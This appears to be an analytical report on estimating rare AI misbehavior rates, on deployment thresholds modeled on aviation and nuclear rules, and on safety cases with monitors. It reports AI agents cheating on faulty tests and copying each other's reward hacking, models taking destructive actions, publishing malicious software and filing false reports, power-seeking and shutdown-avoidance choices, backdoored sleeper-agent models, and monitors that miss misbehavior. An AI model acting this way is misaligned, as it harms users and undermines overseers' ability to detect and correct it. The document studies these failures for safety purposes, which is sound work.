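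The average cost of failures per task can rise even as failures become rarer. If one model fails in one task out of 1,000 and each failure costs $100, the average cost is 10 cents a task. If its successor fails in one task out of 10,000 but each failure costs $5,000, the average cost rises to 50 cents a task. Software reliability theory does not predict such a rise, because it posits no particular connection between a fault's rarity and the harm it does.

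The evidence that this is happening is suggestive but thin. The larger impact of Mythos 5's destructive actions and the incidents of the summer support it. But the independent test of OpenAI's models found that the most severe violation became milder with each version, falling from 10 on a ten-point scale for GPT-5 to 8 for GPT-5.1 and 6 for GPT-5.2, although a variant of GPT-5.2 tuned for chat still produced a 10. Nearly all of the incidents with Mythos Preview, including the worst, involved versions from before its final training.

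The worst case among a hundred million sessions will usually be worse than the worst among a hundred thousand, even if the model is the same. Companies also search their records far more thoroughly than they did a year ago. Anthropic attributes the larger number of reckless incidents with Mythos Preview mainly to the wider range of work people gave it, and to a lesser extent to worse behavior in its early versions. Separating these explanations would require comparing the severity of different models' failures on the same tasks, as Anthropic began to do in June.

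### How much of a curve a few points can support

The simplest curve with a floor is a constant (the floor) plus a term that shrinks by the same factor from each model to the next, and three points determine it exactly. The floor is −5% when the curve is fitted to the total failure rates in the destructive-action test (25.0%, 8.2% and 0.8%), and about −10% when it is fitted to the rule violations of the three Sonnet models. A failure rate can't be negative, so these results mean that both series were still falling too fast at their last point to show any sign of leveling off above zero.

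The two series also don't establish that the rates are heading for zero. The horizontal axis has no natural scale, since one step may be a minor update or a much larger model with a different training mix. Identifying a floor requires knowing what more of the same effort would achieve, and the points can't show this because nobody held the amount of safety work constant between steps. Both series end just before the 2026 models that had mixed results on other tests.

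Measured rates can also fall because of how a test was built. A test made from situations in which one model failed will usually make other models look better, even if they are no better in general. Anthropic points out that its test for inventing the output of unavailable tools uses prompts that Opus 4.6 had failed, so Opus 4.6 scores worse on it than it otherwise would. In its June test of destructive actions, Anthropic reduced a similar bias by starting from the failures of several models and averaging the results. Tests written in response to an incident have the same bias, and developers then train against the behavior those tests measure.

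Developers keep adding tests for misbehavior. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of their system card, has entries for impossible tasks, escapes from isolated test computers and the publication of harmful software, all of which figured in the summer's incidents. Adding tests in response to failures is sensible, but it leaves the most worrying behaviors with the shortest records of measurement.

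The UK AI Security Institute avoided part of this problem in June by running its revised tests on the older models as well as the new one. A developer that keeps its old models can do the same whenever a test changes, so that every model in the series at least faces the same scenarios and scorer. The AI misbehavior rates measured so far show many declines, a few rises and one short stretch that might be level. Even that stretch, for false reports in training, is at a fraction of a percent, well below the rates from other tests a year earlier.

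## Estimating failure rates too low to observe in tests

A model that passes every test may still fail in service, because the tests may have been too few to catch a rare failure. Several measured rates of AI misbehavior are now a fraction of a percent, so developers increasingly have to decide how much to trust test results that show few or no failures.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is approximately exp(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so any failure rate above 3/n would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

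After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials. Small tests can rule out only high rates. In the simulated AI laboratory described by Lynch and colleagues, ten models took no covert action in 20 runs each, but any one of them could still have a rate of covert action as high as 14%.

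The test is also hard for a good model to pass. A model that fails once in two million trials has half the target failure rate of one in a million, but it has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, its rate would have to be about one in 28 million. A developer who wants to allow one failure needs 4.7 million trials instead of three million.

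Comparing two models takes more trials still. The usual formula for the number per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of runs in Anthropic's destructive-action test. Confirming that a successor had halved this to 0.4% would take roughly 5,800 trials per model, in which the two would fail about 46 and 23 times. Detecting a halving takes about 70 failures in total at any low rate, so the number of trials has to grow as the rate falls.

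| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate | Trials per model needed to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 47 million |

### The limits of demonstration by testing

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years.

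Butler and Finelli of NASA also asked whether testers could correct faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs. By that trend, developers of one program would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

Much of the difficulty was the time that testing took. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second in real time, and the equipment was so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only 16 days. Language models are closer to this second case because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Testing three million short answers is easily feasible, but three million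 hour-long agent tasks would keep 1,000 copies busy for 125 days, and a person or program would have to judge every one.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian analysis, in which an assessor revises initial beliefs about the failure rate as evidence comes in. For an assessor with no initial view, the chance that a program survives another s hours after t hours without failure is t/(t + s). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor must first observe a billion such hours or start with strong reasons to believe in the program. An assessor who expects a million hours without failure after only 1,000 hours of testing must have more or less expected that before testing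 began.

A developer's track record is a weak substitute for testing. If a method has produced n successful products and no unsuccessful ones, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that chance is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini thought this calculation was probably optimistic, because it treats every new product as another instance of the same thing. That approximation seems worse for AI models, because developers retrain them and give them harder work.

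### Conservative Bayesian methods

If the conclusion depends so heavily on initial beliefs, an optimistic assessor can get nearly any answer. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, is meant to prevent this. The assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that a program has no faults, and leaves the rest open. The assessor then finds the worst conclusion that could follow from any set of beliefs consistent with those stated.

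Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived a general formula for the worst-case chance that a program will handle a given number of future demands without failing. If the assessor is 90% confident that a program is faultless and it then handles 10,000 demands correctly, the formula gives at least a 97.4% chance that it will handle the next 10,000 too, compared with at least 90% before the test. The worst case is a faulty program that fails about once in 14,000 demands, because a much less reliable one would probably have failed the test and a much more reliable one would probably get through the next 10,000. If the initial confidence is 50%, the minimum chance after the test is 83%.

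These results are reliable only if the initial 90% or 50% is justified. A proof could justify a high figure for a compiler like CompCert, but nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a large language model never misbehaves.

Doubts about whether test results are independent can matter even more. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, considered assessors who were nearly sure of independence but allowed a 5% chance that successes and failures tended to come in runs. As tests without a failure accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence that the failure rate was below one in 10,000 first rose, then fell toward zero.

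A very long clean record starts to look like evidence of a bad test. Even a program that fails only once in a million demands has about one chance in 22,000 of passing ten million independent tests, whereas a bad program can pass any number of tests if they are all too easy or the scorer can't recognize a failure. The effect seems to be much weaker if the assessor also gives some credence to a failure rate of exactly zero. Scorers that overlook serious failures are a practical concern, since Anthropic's newest monitors would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software.

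### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Two newer methods estimate the probability that a prompt leads to misbehavior, instead of recording a pass or a fail. This distinguishes a prompt that leads to misbehavior in one answer out of 5,000 from one that does so in one out of a billion.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest prompts in a small sample to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger one. The procedure has four steps:

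1. Take 100 to 1,000 prompts from the expected pattern of use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that an answer will show the unwanted behavior. Testers can sample many answers or, for one specific answer, calculate its probability directly from the model.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
4. Plot these scores against the logarithm of their rarity (one prompt in 100, one in 1,000 and so on), fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in service.

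The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. It means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 10^−2.7, or one in 460, for 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 for 100,000.

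Most of the experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The method's forecasts for the worst of up to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

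Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to misbehavior as defined here. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions in which it could seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not.

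The method is useful mainly as a warning that a larger deployment will produce failures that the test did not. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the tested number of prompts, whereas a large service handles billions of requests a day. They also assumed that prompts in deployment would resemble those in the test. A line fitted to the ten riskiest prompts out of 1,000 can't reveal a separate cause of misbehavior that only one prompt in ten million would trigger.

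### Sampling from an unsafe variant

When p is tiny, estimating it by direct sampling takes a very large number of model outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They build an unsafe variant of the model, collect its bad answers and correct for how much more often the variant gives them than the original does.

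To build the variant, they compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and add the difference to its activity while it answers. They may also mix the variant's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens, to keep the answers close to ones the original could plausibly give. They try different settings on some of the prompts and keep the one expected to give the most precise estimate. They then sample answers from the variant and have a judge model mark the harmful ones. Each harmful answer is weighted by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the variant. They estimate p for the original by averaging the weights over all the sampled answers, counting harmless ones as zero.

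For example, the variant might answer a prompt harmfully 40% of the time, and each harmful answer might be 4,000 times as probable under the variant as under the original. The original's rate would then be 0.4/4,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples, the variant would produce about 200 harmful answers, while the original would most likely produce none.

In tests on small open models, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Angell and colleagues also showed that checking only one answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B,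 the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

Large samples also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of perfectly safe requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge raised at most about two false alarms per 100,000 of Olmo's answers, but some of the rarest "harmful" answers could still be errors.

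The estimates also changed drastically with wording. One request had a 5 in a trillion chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings had a 0.15% chance, about 300 million times higher. An estimate for one wording is therefore nearly useless for estimating the risk of a whole topic. But Angell and colleagues reliably predicted the worst-case risk on 70% of the reworded requests from the other 30%, so the method could supply the probabilities that Jones and colleagues need.

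The method has two serious limits. First, testers need the model's weights, so usually only the developer can use it on a commercial model. Second, the variant has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. If the original has a rare kind of misbehavior that the variant almost never shows, a sample of realistic size will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues tested the method mainly on harmful requests, with smaller tests of flattery and false statements. All of these tests used single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Extending the method to long agent tasks would require simulating how users and tools respond.

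### Whose failure rate

Even a precise estimate applies only to a particular pattern of use. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a model has no single reliability, because users give it different tasks, phrase them differently and disagree about what counts as a failure. Zhao bases this on earlier results rather than a new experiment. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software in 1993. The point probably matters more for language models, because people use them for almost anything.

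GPT-4o, for instance, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was 90% like the first test and 10% like the second would see errors in 12.7% of tasks, while a user with the opposite mix would see them in 41.2%. Changing only the layout of a prompt also shifted an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points in a study Zhao cites.

A low average failure rate can hide a high rate in a small group of users. If three million trials are sampled in proportion to overall use, only about 3,000 will come from a group that accounts for 0.1% of use. If none of the trials fails, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million for users as a whole, but at one in 1,000 for that group.

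Zhao proposes that developers make narrower claims. For example, a developer could claim with 95% confidence that, for one company's customers and one version of its support service, serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. About 120 conversations without a serious failure would support this claim, if they were independent and represented those customers fairly. The claim would no longer apply if the model, its instructions or the customers' habits changed enough.

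### Failures that spread

All the sample sizes above assume independent trials. Running the same scenario many times makes the trials less independent, because a scenario that provokes misbehavior once will often do so again. If 5,800 trials consist of 580 scenarios run ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 1,050 independent trials. Testers can correct for this if they record which scenario each run came from. Dependence is harder to correct for when agents share memory or work together. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their reliability model to tasks that start in a fresh session, because one task in an agent's workflow can affect the next.

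*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strong the dependence between agents can be. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code that produced whatever the faulty test expected.

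Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

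Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may arise because agents cheat more on some problems than on others. But experiments that changed only what was in the record leave little doubt that seeing cheating makes these agents more likely to cheat.

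The effect has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often such an outbreak would start in ordinary work.

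With copying on this scale, testing agents in isolation would greatly underestimate how often they cheat in teams. If each agent in a team of 16 has a 0.1% chance of starting to cheat, and 94% of the others follow once one has, then some agent starts in about 1.6% of teams. Nearly everyone in those teams then cheats, so about 1.5% of all agents cheat, compared with the 0.1% that testing them separately would find.

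Testing agents in teams would also mislead testers who counted each agent as an independent trial. If agents failed independently at a rate of 1.5%, a test of 192 agents would show no failures only about 5% of the time. If the 192 agents work in 12 such teams, the test shows no failures 83% of the time, because the failures are concentrated in a few teams. The proper unit to count is the team, and 12 teams without a failure are very weak evidence of a low failure rate.

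### How to test a series for a floor

The rate at which Claude models' final reports contradict what they did, most recently 0.18%, is the one series so far that might have leveled off. A developer could find out whether a rate like this has reached a floor as follows:

1. Fix the definition of the behavior, the scorer and a set of scenarios that represents a stated pattern of use. Keep the scenarios out of training, and run them on every model in the series, including the old ones.
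2. Measure the scorer's errors, including its false-alarm rate, by having people recheck flagged answers and a random sample of the rest.
3. Choose a measure of effort, such as the number of corrective training examples, and train versions of one base model with different amounts of it. Five or six amounts, spread over a factor of at least 100, would be a reasonable minimum. Successive commercial models won't do, because too much else changes between them.
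4. Fit the curve c + A/E^b, where E is the effort and c is the floor. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, mention earlier AI reliability models of this general kind, which combine a fixed failure rate with a falling one. The fit supports a floor only if the whole 95% interval for c lies above the scorer's false-alarm rate.
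5. Use the fit to predict the rate at a much higher level of effort, then train that version and measure it.

The last step is the most informative because a floor and a slow decline can look identical over a short range. If the rate of false reports follows the k/t law, doubling the effort should cut it from 0.18% to 0.09%, and confirming that drop would take about 26,000 independent trials per version. Increasing the effort tenfold should cut it to 0.018%, and detecting that larger drop would take only about 5,900 trials per version. More training may therefore take fewer resources than more testing. If the rate stays at 0.18% after ten times the effort, a floor for that method becomes much more likely, although a different method might still get below it.

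The analysis needs raw counts of failures and trials for each version, with each trial labeled by scenario, session and team. It also needs the scorer's error rates, a record of the corrective training and an estimate of how often each scenario occurs in use. Developers hold most of this information but seldom publish it. Even with all of it, the analysis can at best give an upper limit. A model that completes three million representative, independent trials without misbehaving could have a floor anywhere below one in a million.

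## What a persistent failure rate means for deployment thresholds and safety cases

A developer who can show only that misbehavior is rare still has to decide whether it is rare enough. That depends on how many requests the model handles and how much harm a failure can do. Aviation and nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades, and their limits look quite different from most that AI developers have published.

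### Rate, volume and severity

If a model misbehaves once in a million requests and handles a billion requests a day, it misbehaves 1,000 times a day across all its users. But a person who sends it 20 requests a day will experience this about once in 137 years.

For minor harms, 1,000 failures a day may well be tolerable. If each failure wastes ten minutes of someone's time, the total loss is about 170 hours a day, while saving one second on each successful request would save users about 278,000 hours a day.

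The calculation is very different if a failure could be catastrophic. Suppose one request in a million leads to misbehavior and one misbehavior in a million is catastrophic, so that a catastrophe happens once in a trillion requests. A service handling a billion requests a day would cause one every 1,000 days on average, with a 31% chance of at least one within a year. To keep the chance below 1% over ten years, the rate would have to be about one in 360 trillion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about 1.1 quadrillion requests without a catastrophe, or roughly 3,000 years of the service's traffic.

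A single overall misbehavior rate is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. The developer needs a separate limit for each level of harm, and in this example the tolerable rates differ by a factor of 360 million.

### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures of aircraft systems by their effects and sets a maximum rate for each class. The last column below, from Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification*, shows how many objectives software had to meet under DO-178B, an earlier set of guidelines.

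| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 28 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 1 in a billion | 66 |

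The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the one-in-a-billion limit comes from a general aim of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the total. A fleet that flew 100 million hours with all 100 conditions exactly at the limit would have about ten fatal accidents, so the rule allows some catastrophes even though it sounds like a ban on them. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a general-purpose AI model could cause a catastrophe, so a developer who chose a total limit would not know how to divide it.

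The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. A low failure rate doesn't satisfy this design rule. Applied to AI, the rule would prohibit giving a model the power to cause a catastrophe with one unchecked action, however rarely the model misbehaved.

For software, the FAA doesn't expect anyone to measure a failure rate of one in a billion. When a system has too many states to test exhaustively, the applicant can use "development assurance", a documented process for writing requirements, designing, coding and checking that is more rigorous where a failure would do more harm. The target failure rate was a hundred times lower for the catastrophic class than for the hazardous class, but developers had to meet only one more objective, although more of the checks had to be done independently. Rushby calls the connection between the number of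 objectives and the probability of failure a "conundrum".

Rushby, with Littlewood and Strigini, argued that these checks raise the probability that the software has no serious faults at all. That argument does not apply to a model known to misbehave occasionally, because such a model cannot be "possibly perfect" in their sense. Aviation's treatment of hardware seems a better guide. Engineers expect parts to fail at a known rate and design the aircraft to survive those failures. But this works only if the parts fail for separate reasons, which is hard to establish for AI.

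### What nuclear regulators allow engineers to claim

IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, limits how often a safety function may fail. One such function is a valve that opens when pressure gets too high. The standard has four *safety integrity levels*. At level 1, a rarely needed function must fail in less than 1 in 10 demands, and each further level is ten times stricter, down to less than 1 in 10,000 at level 4. Suppose the pressure in a plant gets dangerously high once a year, and its owners will tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail in at most 1 in 5,000 demands, which requires level 3.

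An AI developer could use the same method to decide how reliable a monitor or a gate has to be. The answer would depend on how often the model misbehaves, which determines how often the safeguard has to work, and on how severe the harm would be. If one model misbehaves ten times as often as another and the harm is equally severe, its safeguard can miss only a tenth as large a share of the misbehavior.

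British nuclear regulators also limit how much reliability anyone may claim for a computer-based safety system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, starts by assuming that a computer-based system may fail in about 3 of 10 demands. Engineers can justify a better figure, but the best they may claim for any single system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands. To support that figure with 99% confidence, they would need about 46,000 tests without a failure. The tests have to reflect real use, and each has to start with the system in the same state.

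This is a limit on the failure rate that can be claimed for a system. The actual rate might be much lower than 1 in 10,000, and ONR says that future techniques could justify claiming a lower figure, so the limit is closer to a measurement limit than to a floor on failures. It is workable for reactors because they seldom need their protection systems. At one demand a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one failure every 10,000 years on average. A model with the same failure rate and a billion requests a day would fail about 100,000 times a day.

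Testing alone does not satisfy ONR either. The operator has to show that the developers worked to a high standard, and a separate team has to examine the finished system. If that team finds many faults, they count against the development process, even though the developers can repair them. ONR also publishes a common position in which nuclear regulators note that assessing software cannot stop at testing the finished code. An AI developer could apply the same reasoning and treat any serious misbehavior that outside evaluators find after its own tests as evidence that it missed others.

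### Thresholds for AI

Most thresholds for AI concern what a model can do, not how often it misbehaves. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk and deciding in advance how much risk they will accept. They must define risk tiers by the model's capabilities, and may also use its tendencies or numerical risk estimates. The code sets no maximum rate of misbehavior, but it does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

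The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability in areas such as biology or hacking, but they don't set a maximum rate of misbehavior in use. xAI's August 2025 framework required that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. The limit on lying is lenient, and both limits apply to deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't cap failures in ordinary use.

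| Source of the limit | What it covers | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Each catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| IEC 61508 | Each safety function | From 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 demands, by level |
| ONR | Claims about one computer-based safety system | 1 in 10,000 demands at best |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, in tiers that developers define | None |
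| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities | None for misbehavior in use |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on two kinds of test | 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 |

Setting thresholds by capability makes sense because if a model can't do something catastrophic, nobody has to estimate how often it would. This reason disappears as models improve. Anthropic (2025) published a trial safety argument about Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no number because the company did not understand the ways the model's actions could lead to harm well enough to agree on one.

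Two of the argument's three main claims were about inability, namely that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes and that it could not reliably hide what it was doing. The third was that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic found that the argument also applied to Opus 4.1 but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, and expected that models in the near future might be able to defeat many of its tests and safeguards. Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of serious harm, it has to argue about how often the model would cause it.

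### How a safety case changes

If developers could eliminate a kind of misbehavior, they could base the safety case on the claim that the model does not do it. Otherwise, they have to show that the misbehavior is rare enough, that each occurrence does limited harm, and that someone will detect and repair the damage in time.

Take an invented example of an agent that looks after customers' databases and completes 10 million tasks a year. The misbehavior is deleting data without permission, and the developer wants to show that customers will permanently lose data no more than three times a year. The safety case makes three claims:

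1. *Rate.* The agent makes an unauthorized deletion in at most 1 task in 1,000, or 10,000 times a year. The evidence is 4,600 representative, independent trials without one.
2. *Harm.* Deleted data go to a store that keeps them for 30 days and that the agent cannot change. At most 1 deletion in 10,000 bypasses the store because of a fault, which gives at most one permanent loss a year. The evidence is 46,000 test deletions, all recovered.
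3. *Detection and repair.* A monitor compares each deletion with the customer's instructions and raises an alarm. At most 1 unauthorized deletion in 5,000 goes unnoticed for 30 days, which gives at most two permanent losses a year. The evidence is 23,000 planted deletions, all caught.

Each claim has 99% confidence, so the developer can be at least 97% confident that all three are true. Dividing the argument this way also requires far less testing. The separate claims take about 74,000 trials, while showing directly that the whole system loses data in at most three of 10 million tasks would take about 15 million trials without a loss.

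The developer can also reduce harm without making the model behave better, so a floor on the model's rate of misbehavior is not a floor on harm. If the rate of unauthorized deletions has leveled off at 1 in 1,000, a monitor that misses half as many will still reduce total losses from three to two.

Detection also limits how long a worse version of the model stays in use. At the claimed maximum, the monitor would catch about 27 unauthorized deletions a day. If an update raised that number tenfold, a developer whose rule is to withdraw the agent's permission to delete after 60 alarms in a day would do so within about five hours. Customers would lose a useful function for a while, but *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that in aircraft, an unintended function is often more dangerous than a lost one.

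The monitor can fail too, perhaps without anyone noticing. When a catastrophe requires two failures and one of them can remain hidden, the FAA multiplies the hidden failure's rate by the time it can go undetected, and accepts a result of up to 1 in 1,000 where that limit is practical. If a backup fails once in 10,000 hours and a check finds the problem within ten hours, the result is 1 in 1,000. Combined with a main system that fails once in a million hours, this gives one catastrophe in a billion hours. Checking the backup only every 1,000 hours would make a catastrophe 100 times as likely. An AI developer could check a monitor in the same way, by regularly planting misbehavior that it should catch. The developer could not reasonably claim that the monitor catches everything, and ONR tells inspectors to reject any claim of 100% fault detection.

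This safety case depends on the harm being reversible. If the agent published a customer's data instead of deleting it, the store would be useless and an alarm would come too late. The developer would have to block the action beforehand or show that the agent attempts it extremely rarely. A commenter on *AI demands unprecedented reliability* describes a last defense used in nuclear power, the core catcher, which is a concrete floor shaped to separate molten fuel into amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. It is designed for the case where every earlier defense has failed, and it works without pumps or software. The commenter argues that developers should expect an AI system to escape its containment occasionally and should have a simple plan for when it does. Such a plan is hard to devise for a system much more capable than its developers.

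### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying failure rates is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Two independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts will both fail once in a million. But if the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts, which is 100 times as often.

Shared failures also determine which improvements are worthwhile. A third safeguard that fails only once in 1,000 attempts adds almost nothing if the cases that defeat both existing safeguards also defeat it. One that fails once in ten attempts, but for unrelated reasons, reduces the combined failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Making each of the original safeguards ten times as reliable would have about the same effect if a tenth of the first one's failures still defeated the second.

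A developer can estimate the overlap by collecting attempts that got past the first safeguard and trying them on the second. If the second stops all of 30 such attempts, the overlap is below 10% with 95% confidence. Showing that the two safeguards are effectively independent requires an overlap of about 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 such attempts to establish. Because the first safeguard fails only once in 1,000 attempts, collecting those 3,000 takes about three million attempts. Showing a combined failure rate of one in a million directly would take the same number, so a developer who assumes independence is assuming most of what the safety case was supposed to prove.

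The protection systems at the Sizewell B nuclear plant needed a combined failure rate of 1 in 10 million demands, with 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, notes that the justification relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. Whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent "remains an open question". ONR therefore still expects a simple hardware backup where the required failure rate is lower than one computer system can achieve, unless the operator makes a special case.

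ONR is also wary of adding up small credits from many weak systems. It normally allows them a combined claim of no better than about 1 failure in 10. If the store and the monitor in the database example were only weak systems, the lowest figure the developer could claim would be 1,000 permanent losses a year, not three. ONR did not write the rule for databases, and a well-built store would deserve more credit. But many AI safeguards are themselves language models with error rates of a few percent or more, and the rule seems about right for a combination of them.

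Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven techniques for aligning AI would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven conditions that could cause failure, such as sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned from early in training, and collusion between AI systems.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training, namely reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to models generalizing from alignment training in dangerous ways. The most complementary pair of affordable techniques was debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal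 activity directly. In Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalization is the only condition that clearly threatens both.

These are judgments about when techniques could fail, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They did not measure how often any two techniques fail on the same case. Some entries in their table are also doubtful. For example, iterated amplification builds up a model's abilities by having a person divide hard tasks into easier ones. Dung and Mai list it in the table as safe from deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also leave out monitoring, which might fail for different reasons than training does.

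There is some experimental evidence that different safeguards can fail on the same problem. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training could not reliably remove the behavior, even when combined. More recently, Anthropic's newest monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken belief that the real internet was a simulation.

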